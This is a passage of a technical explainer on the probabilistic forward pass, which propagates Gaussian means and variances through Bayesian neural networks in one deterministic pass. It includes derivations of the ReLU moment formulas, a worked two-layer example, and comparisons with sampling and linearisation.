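# The probabilistic forward pass: carrying Gaussian weights and activations through a neural network in one pass

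## What the single pass computes and what it replaces

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, called its pre-activation, and applies a simple non-linear function to get its activation. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Ordinary training finds a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead, so its output for a given input is also a distribution. If that distribution is wide, the prediction should not be relied on too heavily.

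The usual way to estimate the output distribution of a network with random weights is to draw a complete set of weights, run the network, and repeat this a few dozen or a few hundred times to see how much the outputs vary. The probabilistic forward pass (PFP) replaces all those runs with a single deterministic one. It represents each activation by a mean and a variance, and each layer has a formula that computes the means and variances of its outputs from those of its inputs. The drawback is that the result depends on several approximations.

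### The distribution over the weights

Write $W$ for all the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior $p(W)$, which expresses what one believes about the weights before seeing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$p(W\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid W)\,p(W)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The left-hand side is the weight posterior. It assigns high probability to weight settings that explain the data well, and if the data don't determine a weight, that weight's distribution stays wide.

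Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, because the denominator is an integral over every possible setting of what may be millions of weights. *Probabilistic Methods for Resource Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Roth, 2021), the doctoral thesis that sets out the PFP in full, also describes the posterior as highly nonlinear and multimodal, meaning that it has many separate peaks. Some of those peaks exist because swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so every good solution has many equivalents.

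So in practice one fits a simpler distribution $q(W)$ and uses it in place of the true posterior. Nearly always $q$ is an independent Gaussian for each weight, the so-called mean-field form:

$$q(W) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i \mid \mu_i, \sigma_i^2).$$

Each weight now has two parameters, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, instead of one. The standard way to fit them is stochastic variational inference (SVI), which runs the network on sampled weights and adjusts every $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by gradient descent.

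### The predictive integral, and two ways round it

Given a new input $x$, the Bayesian prediction for the output $y$ averages over everything the weights might be:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,W)\,p(W\mid\mathcal{D})\,dW.$$

The predictive distribution is the sum of the network's predictions under every setting of the weights, each counted in proportion to how plausible that setting is. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a beginner's introduction to the field, notes that one can read this as a form of model averaging.

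The integral remains intractable even with $q(W)$ in place of the posterior, because the network is non-linear in its weights and the distribution that results from passing a Gaussian through several non-linear layers has no closed form. Prediction therefore needs an approximation too.

Monte Carlo sampling is the brute-force answer. Draw $S$ sets of weights from $q$ and average:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y\mid x,W_s),\qquad W_s\sim q(W).$$

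With enough draws, sampling converges on the right answer for the chosen $q$, whatever the shape of the output distribution. But the error shrinks only with the square root of $S$, so halving it takes four times as many passes. The number of draws needed also depends on the quantity being estimated. Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), who built a PFP for small ARM processors, found that the estimate of noise in the data barely changes as the number of samples grows. The estimate of uncertainty that comes from the weights needs many more samples, especially on unfamiliar inputs, where it is most useful.

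Averaging over a very small number $S$ of weight draws can be less accurate than not sampling at all. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) tested a Bayesian version of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photo collection. Averaging two weight draws gave 76.4% accuracy and four gave 76.9%, while running the network once with every weight set to its mean gave 77.2%.

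The mean network is the simpler alternative. It takes one ordinary pass and discards every $\sigma$, so its output has no spread due to the weights. It also gets the average prediction wrong. Take a single ReLU unit whose pre-activation, over the possible weights, has mean 0 and variance 1. In the mean network the pre-activation is exactly 0, and so is the output. But half of all weight draws make the pre-activation positive, so the output over draws has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.40$ and variance about 0.34. The next layer therefore receives 0 when its average input should be 0.40. Similar errors, of varying size, occur at every non-linear unit in the network.

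### One pass on mean–variance pairs

The PFP works out the 0.40 and the 0.34 directly. In place of each layer there is an operator that acts on means and variances,

$$(\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}}) \;\mapsto\; (\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}}),$$

and the whole network becomes a chain of such operators. The input $x$ is a known quantity, so it enters with variance zero. Uncertainty first appears when the first layer multiplies $x$ by uncertain weights, and every later layer passes on the uncertainty it receives and adds some from its own weights. At the end there is a mean and a variance for each output. For a regression problem that is very nearly the answer. For classification a little work remains, because the Gaussian sits over the raw scores (the logits) and someone still has to turn it into class probabilities.

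Moment propagation is a family of methods that carry means and variances, or covariances, analytically through the layers. The methods differ in how they treat the non-linear functions. Some use linearisation, which replaces the function with its tangent at the mean, so the new mean is just the function applied to the old mean. Wieczorek and colleagues point out that a method which linearises every layer reproduces the mean network's activations all the way to the final layer, and only the variances add new information. The PFP instead uses moment matching, which computes the true mean and variance of the function's output and passes on a Gaussian with those values. In the ReLU example, this moves the mean from 0 to 0.40.

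### Three approximations on top of one another

The error starts with the weights, before the pass begins. The independent Gaussians in $q(W)$ cannot represent several peaks, or a pair of weights that the data link so that one must fall when the other rises. Monte Carlo sampling from the same $q$ has the same limitations, however many samples are drawn.

The method also treats the activations as Gaussian. This relies on the central limit theorem, since a pre-activation is a sum of many random terms, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian as the number of terms grows. The approximation is reasonable in a layer with several hundred inputs of similar size, but not in one with three. In the first layer, the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian because the inputs are fixed numbers and a fixed combination of Gaussian weights is Gaussian. From the next layer on, each term in the sum is a random weight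 times a random activation, and such a product is not Gaussian even if both factors are. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) traces an additional error to this multiplication in Bayesian networks with as little as one hidden layer. The ReLU also makes the activations non-Gaussian. In the example above, half of the probability sits at exactly zero and the other half forms a one-sided bell curve.

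The shape of a ReLU's output distribution does not affect the next weighted sum's computed mean and variance, because the formula uses only the mean and variance of each input. A Gaussian and a spike at zero plus a truncated Gaussian give the same result if their means and variances match. The error comes one step later, when the next non-linear function must be averaged over a whole distribution and the pass uses a Gaussian. Roth stresses that the calculation also requires only the means and variances of the weights, and used it for networks whose weights can take just a few discrete values.

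Finally, the PFP treats the activations within a layer as independent of one another. For the first hidden layer this is exactly true, because each unit has its own weights and the inputs are fixed. It stops being true one layer further on. All the units of the second hidden layer receive the same uncertain activations, so if one of those happens to run high, many units shift together. The covariance between two of their pre-activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ is

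$$\operatorname{cov}(a_i,a_j)=\sum_k \mu_{w_{ik}}\,\mu_{w_{jk}}\operatorname{Var}[x_k],$$

where $x_k$ is an activation from the layer below and the $\mu$s are mean weights. The PFP sets this to zero. Suppose two activations each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Their sum has variance 3, and the PFP computes 2. Their difference has variance 1, and the PFP again computes 2. So the neglected correlations can make the stated uncertainty too small or too large, depending on the signs of the weights above.

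In a fully connected network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, the hidden pre-activations are exactly Gaussian and independent, and the ReLU formulas are exact, so the mean and variance of each output are exact for the given $q$. Only the shape of the output distribution and the correlations between outputs are wrong. With more hidden layers, the means and variances also start to deviate from their exact values.

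Experiments are easier to interpret when the sources of error are kept separate. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* uses a common kind of test. It trains a Bayesian network by sampling, treats the trained network's Monte Carlo predictions as the truth, and measures how far several analytic methods deviate from them on two small regression datasets. Moment matching with exact formulas came closest. The comparison is a good test of the Gaussian and independence approximations, but it cannot detect an error in $q$ because the analytic and Monte Carlo predictions both use the same $q$. The two sets of predictions could agree perfectly and both be confidently wrong about the data.

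### What counts as good uncertainty

More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights, but it cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Klein and colleagues illustrate the two with a network trained on handwritten digits. When the input is a scrawl halfway between two digits, a single draw of the weights already splits its probability between the classes. When the input is a photograph of a piece of clothing, which was not in the training data, each draw tends to give a confident prediction, but the draws disagree with one another. This disagreement is the epistemic part, and the mean network cannot capture it because it has only one set of weights.

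A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Calibration can improve while accuracy falls. In the ResNet-50 experiment above, the mean network had an ECE of 3.48%, while the average of two weight draws had an ECE of 1.18% but classified fewer images correctly.

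Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 on the right class adds 0.11 to the sum being averaged and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The score reflects both accuracy and calibration.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data. The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

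### Where the method came from

The PFP's formulas predate it. Frey and Hinton (1999), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, worked out the mean and variance of a unit's output when its input is Gaussian. They covered several kinds of unit, including rectified ones, and the PFP's ReLU rule is the same expression. However, their weights were fixed numbers, and the Gaussians described the hidden units of a generative model. Wang and Manning (2013), in *Fast dropout training*, used a Gaussian approximation, justified by the central limit theorem, to avoid sampling in dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step. They reported an order of magnitude speedup. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave each weight its own Gaussian. Their method sends means and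 variances forward through the layers, then sends gradients back to update the weights' means and variances. The forward half is essentially the PFP, though they developed it for training fully connected regression networks.

Wolfgang Roth and Franz Pernkopf, at Graz University of Technology, then combined the idea with variational inference in a 2016 workshop paper. The objective that stochastic variational inference maximises contains an average over the weights, which normally has to be estimated from noisy samples. A short 2017 summary from their Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory, *Variational Inference in Neural Networks using an Approximate Closed-Form Objective*, explains how a probabilistic forward pass gives that objective and its gradient in closed form, and yields predictions with uncertainties as a by-product. Roth's thesis later used "probabilistic forward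 pass" as the name of the method. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) also aimed to remove sampling noise from training.

Interest in single-pass prediction was limited for years because hardly anyone could fit a decent weight posterior to a large network. According to Wieczorek and colleagues, that changed with recent variational optimisers, particularly IVON, which yields a mean and a variance for each weight with nearly the same training compute as the standard optimiser AdamW. Prediction is now the computationally demanding step, and a single analytic pass can help most there. Klein and colleagues put the PFP on embedded processors in 2025. For transformers, a method called Streamlining had already carried variances through the network by linearising its activation functions and normalisation layers. In 2026, Wieczorek and colleagues replaced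 those linear approximations with moment-based rules and extended variance propagation to multimodal transformers, which take in images and text together. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) applied variance propagation to flow-matching models, which generate data by following a learned velocity field step by step, and carried the variance along the whole trajectory. Researchers are also still working on sampling. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) keeps the repeated passes and tries to make them practical by running them in parallel.

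## Carrying a mean and a variance through one layer

The PFP needs one rule for a layer's weighted sums and another for its non-linear function. A network small enough to calculate by hand shows what both rules do.

The network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, which is a weighted sum of the two hidden activations. It has no biases. The weight means are 0.5 and 0.25 for the first hidden unit, −0.5 and 0.25 for the second, and 1 and −1 for the output. All six weights are independent Gaussians with variance 0.04. The input is (1, 2).

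In the mean network, the pre-activations are 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 and −0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0. The ReLU changes neither, so the output is 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 1.0. But over all possible weight draws, the output has a mean of about 0.824 and a standard deviation of 0.56. The PFP computes this mean and standard deviation without drawing any weights.

### The weighted sum

Take one unit with inputs $x_j$, weights $w_j$ and bias $b$. Its pre-activation is

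$$a=\sum_j w_j x_j + b.$$

Suppose that the weights and the bias are independent of one another and of the inputs. The mean is then easy, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages:

$$\mu_a=\sum_j \mu_{w_j}\mu_{x_j}+\mu_b.$$

This is the same sum that the mean network computes, with mean inputs in place of single values.

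The variance takes a little more work. For independent weights, the variance of the sum is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a)=\sum_j\operatorname{Var}(w_jx_j)+\sum_{j\neq k}\mu_{w_j}\mu_{w_k}\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,x_k)+\sigma_b^2.$$

The middle sum contains the correlations between inputs. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* has a version of the pass that keeps it. The PFP treats the inputs as independent, so it drops the middle sum and only the variance of each product remains. For a single product,

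$$\operatorname{Var}(wx)=\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]-\mu_w^2\mu_x^2 .$$

Now substitute $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=\sigma_w^2+\mu_w^2$ and collect terms:

$$\operatorname{Var}(wx)=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]+\mu_w^2\left(\mathbb{E}[x^2]-\mu_x^2\right).$$

The bracket is the variance of $x$. Summing over the inputs gives the rule for the layer:

$$\sigma_a^2=\sum_j\left(\sigma_{w_j}^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]+\mu_{w_j}^2\,\sigma_{x_j}^2\right)+\sigma_b^2 .$$

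Since $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=\mu_x^2+\sigma_x^2$, the same rule also has a form with three terms per input:

$$\sigma_a^2=\sum_j\left(\sigma_{w_j}^2\mu_{x_j}^2+\mu_{w_j}^2\sigma_{x_j}^2+\sigma_{w_j}^2\sigma_{x_j}^2\right)+\sigma_b^2 .$$

The first term is the spread that an uncertain weight causes when the input is at its mean. The second is uncertainty from earlier layers, scaled by the mean weight. The last is nonzero only when both the weight and the input are uncertain, and it is usually small because it is the product of two variances.

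The two forms are equal, but one takes the mean and the second raw moment $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ of every input, and the other takes the mean and the variance. Klein and colleagues implemented both and use whichever needs less computation for a given layer. They warn that a layer's output and the next layer's input must use the same representation. A mismatch is easy to introduce and raises no error message. If second moments are passed to the last layer of the small network as variances, the output variance is 1.39 instead of 0.316.

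Let $M$ be the matrix of a layer's weight means and $V$ the matrix of its weight variances. Computing the output mean takes one matrix product, $M\mu_x$. Computing the output variance takes two more when the terms are grouped as Wieczorek and colleagues do. One multiplies $V+M\odot M$ (where $\odot$ means entry by entry) by the input variances, and the other multiplies $V$ by the squared input means. The total is three products, compared with one for an ordinary layer.

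Wieczorek and colleagues add the bias's mean and variance at the end, as above, while Hernández-Lobato and Adams append a constant input with mean 1 and variance 0, so the bias becomes one more weight. Hernández-Lobato and Adams also divide each weighted sum by the square root of the number of incoming connections, so that a unit's scale does not depend on the width of the layer below. This divides the variance by the number of incoming connections, so a formula copied from one implementation into another may need adjusting for this factor.

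The derivation requires each weight to be independent of the inputs it multiplies. This holds in a feed-forward network in which every layer has its own weights. It fails if the network uses the same random weights twice in succession, as a recurrent network does, because the inputs to the second use already depend on those weights.

### The first layer

In the first layer the inputs are known numbers, with variance zero and $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=x^2$. Two of the three variance terms vanish:

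$$\mu_a=\sum_j\mu_{w_j}x_j,\qquad \sigma_a^2=\sum_j\sigma_{w_j}^2x_j^2 .$$

For the small network, both hidden units have variance 0.04 × 1² + 0.04 × 2² = 0.20, and their means are 1 and 0. The variance here depends only on the weight variances and the magnitudes of the inputs, not on the weight means.

These are the exact mean and variance, and the pre-activation is exactly Gaussian. Wagner, Wu and Huber (2023), in *Kalman Bayesian Neural Networks for Closed-form Online Learning*, use this fact in a method that trains a network one example at a time. Their weights can be correlated within a unit, so each unit has a covariance matrix $C_w$ instead of a list of variances, and the first-layer variance is $x^{\top}C_wx$. They point out that this is the prediction step of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. When $C_w$ is diagonal, the variance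 reduces to the sum above.

### The ReLU's mean and second moment

The next step is to compute the mean and variance of $h=\max(0,a)$ when $a$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The formulas use the standard Gaussian density, $\phi(z)=e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and its distribution function $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard Gaussian is below $z$.

Write $a=\mu+\sigma z$, with $z$ a standard Gaussian, and let $\alpha=\mu/\sigma$. The unit is on when $a>0$, which means $z>-\alpha$, and by symmetry that has probability $\Phi(\alpha)$. When the unit is off it contributes nothing, so the integrals run only over the part where it is on:

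$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\int_{-\alpha}^{\infty}(\mu+\sigma z)\,\phi(z)\,dz .$$

The first part of the integral is $\mu\,\Phi(\alpha)$. For the second, note that the derivative of $\phi(z)$ is $-z\phi(z)$, so the integral of $z\phi(z)$ from $-\alpha$ upwards is $\phi(\alpha)$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\mu\,\Phi(\alpha)+\sigma\,\phi(\alpha).$$

The second moment comes from squaring $\mu+\sigma z$ under the same integral. The only new piece is the integral of $z^2\phi(z)$, which integration by parts turns into $\Phi(\alpha)-\alpha\phi(\alpha)$. Adding the pieces, and using $\sigma^2\alpha=\mu\sigma$, gives

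$$\mathbb{E}[h^2]=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\alpha)+\mu\sigma\,\phi(\alpha).$$

The variance is $\mathbb{E}[h^2]-\mathbb{E}[h]^2$. Wieczorek and colleagues use a shorter equivalent, $\sigma^2\Phi(\alpha)+\mu_h(\mu-\mu_h)$, where $\mu_h$ is the mean just computed. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* writes the mean as $\sigma$ times a "soft ReLU" of $\alpha$, the function $\phi(\alpha)+\alpha\Phi(\alpha)$. Like the ordinary ReLU, this function is close to zero for very negative $\alpha$ and close to $\alpha$ for large positive $\alpha$, but it bends smoothly where the ReLU has a corner. Many programming libraries supply the error function erf rather than $\Phi$. Substituting $\Phi(z)=\tfrac12\left(1+\operatorname{erf}(z/\sqrt2)\right)$ gives the form of the mean that Klein and colleagues implement.

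Both hidden units of the small network have $\sigma=\sqrt{0.20}\approx0.447$. For the first, $\alpha=1/0.447\approx2.236$, which gives $\Phi(\alpha)\approx0.9873$ and $\phi(\alpha)\approx0.0327$. Its moments are

$$\mathbb{E}[h_1]\approx 1\times0.9873+0.447\times0.0327\approx1.002,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[h_1^2]\approx 1.20\times0.9873+0.447\times0.0327\approx1.199 ,$$

and so its variance is 1.199 − 1.004 ≈ 0.195. This unit is on in 98.7% of weight draws, so the ReLU barely changes it. The mean moves from 1 to 1.002 and the variance from 0.20 to 0.195.

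The second unit has $\alpha=0$, with $\Phi(0)=0.5$ and $\phi(0)\approx0.3989$. Its mean output is 0.447 × 0.3989 ≈ 0.178, whereas it outputs 0 in the mean network. Its second moment is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.1, so its variance is 0.1 − 0.032 ≈ 0.068, about a third of the input variance.

Hernández-Lobato and Adams derive the same mean and variance by treating the ReLU output as a mixture of a spike at zero, with probability $\Phi(-\alpha)$, and a Gaussian truncated at zero, with probability $\Phi(\alpha)$. The truncated part has mean $\mu+\sigma\gamma$, where $\gamma=\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$. The total variance has one term for the spread within the truncated part and another for the spread between that part and the spike. For the second hidden unit these terms are about 0.036 and 0.032, so nearly half of its variance comes from uncertainty about whether the unit is on.

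### Numerical trouble at the edges

Units that are almost always off need some care in code. At $\alpha=-5$ the mean, in units of $\sigma$, is 1.487 × 10⁻⁶ minus 1.433 × 10⁻⁶, so the subtraction loses more than one significant digit, and the loss grows as $\alpha$ falls further. The mixture form has a second problem because $\gamma$ is the ratio of two very small numbers, and both round to zero once $\alpha$ is negative enough.

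Hernández-Lobato and Adams switch formulas when $\alpha$ is below −30, and use the approximation

$$\gamma\approx-\alpha-\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{2}{\alpha^3}.$$

That threshold is safe in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, which most neural-network code uses, $\phi$ and $\Phi$ both underflow to zero near $\alpha=-14$, so the switch has to happen at a less negative $\alpha$. The form $\mu\Phi(\alpha)+\sigma\phi(\alpha)$ does not divide by $\Phi$, so the same underflow only makes the mean zero, which is harmless for a prediction.

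At the other extreme, when a pre-activation has zero variance, computing $\alpha=\mu/\sigma$ divides by zero. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the output mean approaches the ordinary ReLU of $\mu$ and the output variance approaches zero, so code can either handle zero variance separately or set a small minimum variance.

### Replacing the output with a Gaussian

The exact distribution of a ReLU's output is hard to carry forward because the next layer would have to combine hundreds of mixtures of spikes and truncated Gaussians, and the layer after that would have to combine the results. Moment matching avoids this by replacing each output's exact distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

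*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* defines the procedure as a recursion that starts with the input distribution. Each step computes the exact mean and covariance of a layer's output for a Gaussian input, then passes a Gaussian with that mean and covariance to the next layer. This differs from fitting one Gaussian to the network's true output, because every layer after the first receives an approximation. For a single layer, the Gaussian with matching moments has a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) from the layer's true output distribution than any other Gaussian.

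Even the best Gaussian can fit a ReLU's output poorly. The Gaussian that replaces the second hidden unit's output has mean 0.178 and standard deviation 0.261, so about a quarter of its probability lies below zero, where a ReLU's output can never be. The first unit's Gaussian has only about 1% there. The poor fit adds no error at the next weighted sum, which uses only means and variances.

### The output of the small network

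The output weights have means 1 and −1, so the output mean is 1.002 − 0.178 ≈ 0.824. The variance follows from the weighted-sum rule, with the second moments 1.199 and 0.100 and the variances 0.195 and 0.068:

$$\sigma_y^2\approx0.04\times(1.199+0.100)+1^2\times0.195+(-1)^2\times0.068\approx0.316 .$$

The table follows the network from left to right.

| Quantity | Mean | Variance | Mean network |
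|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation, hidden unit 1 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.0 |
| Pre-activation, hidden unit 2 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.0 |
| Activation, hidden unit 1 | 1.002 | 0.195 | 1.0 |
| Activation, hidden unit 2 | 0.178 | 0.068 | 0.0 |
| Output | 0.824 | 0.316 | 1.0 |

The three-term form shows where the output's variance comes from. Uncertainty in the hidden activations contributes 0.264, or about 84%. Uncertainty in the output weights, applied to the mean activations, adds 0.041, and the term that combines both uncertainties adds 0.011.

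Nearly all of the gap between 0.824 and 1.0 comes from the second hidden unit, which subtracts nothing in the mean network but 0.178 on average over the weight draws. Sampling would find the gap, but with 30 draws the standard error of the average output is 0.56/√30 ≈ 0.10, more than half the size of the gap. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes over 3,000 draws.

The values 0.824 and 0.316 are exact apart from rounding because the input is fixed, the weights are independent and there is only one hidden layer. The calculation doesn't use the Gaussians that moment matching substituted for the activations, and it would be just as exact with 1,000 hidden units.

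Only the shape of the output distribution is approximate. Both hidden units are off in about 0.6% of weight draws (0.0127 × 0.5), so the output is exactly zero in those draws. The true distribution therefore has a small spike at zero, and the rest is a mixture of products of Gaussian weights with truncated Gaussians.

### Linearisation, the cheaper alternative

A simpler way to get through a non-linear function $g$ is to replace it with its tangent at the mean:

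$$g(a)\approx g(\mu)+g'(\mu)\,(a-\mu).$$

This is linearisation, or the delta method. The average of $a-\mu$ is zero, so the mean of the right-hand side is $g(\mu)$, and its variance is $g'(\mu)^2\sigma^2$. The method works for any differentiable function and needs no integrals.

Neither this mean nor the mean of a weighted sum depends on any variance, so the propagated means always equal the mean network's activations. A fully linearised pass on the small network gives an output mean of 1.0 whatever the weight variances are.

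Its variance depends on an arbitrary choice here, because the second hidden unit sits exactly at the ReLU's corner, where the slope is undefined. The output variance is 0.248 if the code sets that slope to 0, and 0.456 if it sets it to 1. The exact value is 0.316.

The error from linearising a ReLU depends only on $\alpha$, the distance from the corner in standard deviations. The next table gives means in units of $\sigma$ and variances in units of $\sigma^2$.

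| $\alpha=\mu/\sigma$ | Exact mean | Linearised mean | Exact variance | Linearised variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.068 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0 | 0.341 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 1 | 0.751 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.008 | 2 | 0.960 | 1 |

Linearisation is nearly right when the input's mean is two standard deviations from the ReLU's corner, but poor when it is within one. It always puts the output mean too low because the ReLU is convex. Since every unit errs in the same direction, the errors do not average out within a layer. The output weights may cancel some of them or, as in the small network, leave one uncancelled.

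For a smooth function $g$, the second-order Taylor expansion gives the mean of $g(a)$ as approximately $g(\mu)+\tfrac12g''(\mu)\sigma^2$, and linearisation omits the second term. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* proves a theorem about the resulting error in networks with fixed weights and a random input. It measures error by how far the averages of smooth test functions differ between the true distribution and the approximation. As the input variance shrinks, the error of linearisation generally falls in proportion to the variance, while the error of moment matching falls in proportion to the square of the variance. The paper also reports a simulation of a deep network with sine activations in which the error of moment matching fell at this quadratic rate.

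The theorem requires an activation function with bounded derivatives up to the fourth order, so it does not cover the ReLU. When the input's mean is at the ReLU's corner, the linearised mean is off by $0.399\sigma$, so halving the variance reduces the error by only 29%.

Linearisation can be very inaccurate when the input variance is large. The same paper gives the example of $\sin(X)$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The sine has slope 1 at zero, so linearisation gives an output variance of $\sigma^2$. The true variance is $(1-e^{-2\sigma^2})/2$, which never exceeds one half. With an input variance of 4, linearisation gives 4, while the true variance is about 0.50.

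On trained networks the difference is smaller but still visible. Wieczorek and colleagues replaced the exact activation moments in their method, Calibrated Variance Propagation, with linearised ones and left everything else unchanged. Averaged over six image and image-with-text benchmarks, ECE rose from 2.19% to 3.52%, NLL rose from 1.33 to 1.37, and accuracy fell from 78.8% to 78.6%. The method also rescales variances at several layers to fit held-out data, which can hide some of the harm from linearisation, so the comparison probably understates how much linearisation would hurt a pass without rescaling.

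### Other activation functions

Moment matching needs a formula for each activation function. Any function made of two straight lines meeting at zero reuses the ReLU integrals. Wagner and colleagues give the case $\max(c_1a,\,c_2a)$ with $0\le c_1<c_2$, which includes the leaky ReLU, a version that lets a little of the negative side through. Its mean is

$$c_1\mu+(c_2-c_1)\left(\mu\,\Phi(\alpha)+\sigma\,\phi(\alpha)\right),$$

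and its second moment has the same structure with squared slopes. A step function that outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise is simpler still. Its mean is $\Phi(\alpha)$, the probability that the unit is on, and its variance is $\Phi(\alpha)(1-\Phi(\alpha))$. Linearisation cannot handle a step at all, since the slope is zero wherever it exists.

The GELU, $a\,\Phi(a)$, is a smooth relative of the ReLU and is common in transformers. With $u=\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, its mean under a Gaussian input is

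$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/u)+\frac{\sigma^2}{u}\,\phi(\mu/u).$$

The variance was harder. According to Wieczorek and colleagues, an earlier derivation left it as an infinite series, which any program has to truncate, and *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* then gave a closed form.

For the logistic sigmoid, $s(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, the output mean and variance have no exact formula. The usual trick replaces the sigmoid with the similar curve $\Phi(\lambda a)$, choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{\pi/8}$ so that the two have the same slope at zero. With $t=\sqrt{1+\lambda^2\sigma^2}$, the mean is $m\approx\Phi(\lambda\mu/t)$, and Wagner and colleagues approximate the variance as $m(1-m)(1-1/t)$. They describe these approximations as tight, which is fair for the mean but less so for the variance when $\sigma$ is small. At $\mu=0$ the formula tends to $0.049\sigma^2$, while the true variance tends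 to $\sigma^2/16=0.0625\sigma^2$, so the formula is about 21% too low. Linearisation does better here, because it gives $0.0625\sigma^2$. The hyperbolic tangent behaves the same way, because $\tanh(a)=2s(2a)-1$.

### Where exactness ends

Suppose the small network's output is instead the pre-activation of a unit in a second hidden layer. The PFP puts the pre-activation's exact mean and variance, 0.824 and 0.316, into the ReLU formula, which gives a mean activation of 0.841. This result is no longer exact, because the formula assumes a Gaussian pre-activation and this one is not Gaussian.

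Multiplying random weights by random activations causes this. The product of two independent standard Gaussians has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but its average fourth power is 9 instead of 3. It is more sharply peaked at zero and has much heavier tails. Adding many such products makes the distribution closer to Gaussian. For a sum of $n$ independent products, scaled to variance 1, the average fourth power is $3+6/n$, which is 3.06 with 100 inputs and 6 with two, the number in the small network.

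*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* gives an example in which the recursion is badly wrong. The input is a standard Gaussian. The first unit outputs 2 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has mean 1 and variance 1. The second unit outputs 1 if the first unit's output exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so it never fires. But moment matching treats the first unit's output as a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. If the second unit's output is then multiplied by a weight of 100, the pass gives a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 15, although the true output is always zero. The example was designed to break the paper's own method, and its single unit per layer and hard steps make it very different from a wide ReLU network.

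Independence also fails in the second hidden layer, because its units share random inputs. If the small network had a second output with weight means 1 and 1, the covariance between the two outputs would be 0.195 − 0.068 ≈ 0.127 by the covariance formula given earlier. Since both outputs have variance 0.316, their correlation would be 0.40. The PFP's mean and variance for each output would still be exact. But if another layer added the two outputs with weights fixed at 1, the sum would have a variance of 0.886, while the PFP would compute 0.631.

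## Keeping or dropping the correlations between activations

The two outputs of the extended small network have a covariance of 0.127 and a correlation of 0.40, although all the weights are independent. Both outputs increase with $h_1$, but they change in opposite directions as $h_2$ increases. The covariance is positive because $h_1$ varies more than $h_2$.

The PFP ignores this covariance, so it computes a variance of 0.158 for the average of the two outputs, where the true value is 0.221, and 0.631 for their difference, where the true value is 0.377. The same problem affects any two units from the second random layer onwards, and the next layer consists entirely of sums and differences of such units.

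*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* gives the rule for keeping the correlations through a weighted sum. With independent weights and biases, and $\Sigma_h$ for the covariance matrix of the incoming activations, it is

$$\Sigma_a=M\,\Sigma_h\,M^{\top}+\operatorname{diag}\!\left(V\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]+\sigma_b^2\right),$$

where $M$ and $V$ hold the weight means and variances as before. The uncertainty of the layer's own weights enters only on the diagonal, because no two units share a weight. For the two outputs the rule gives

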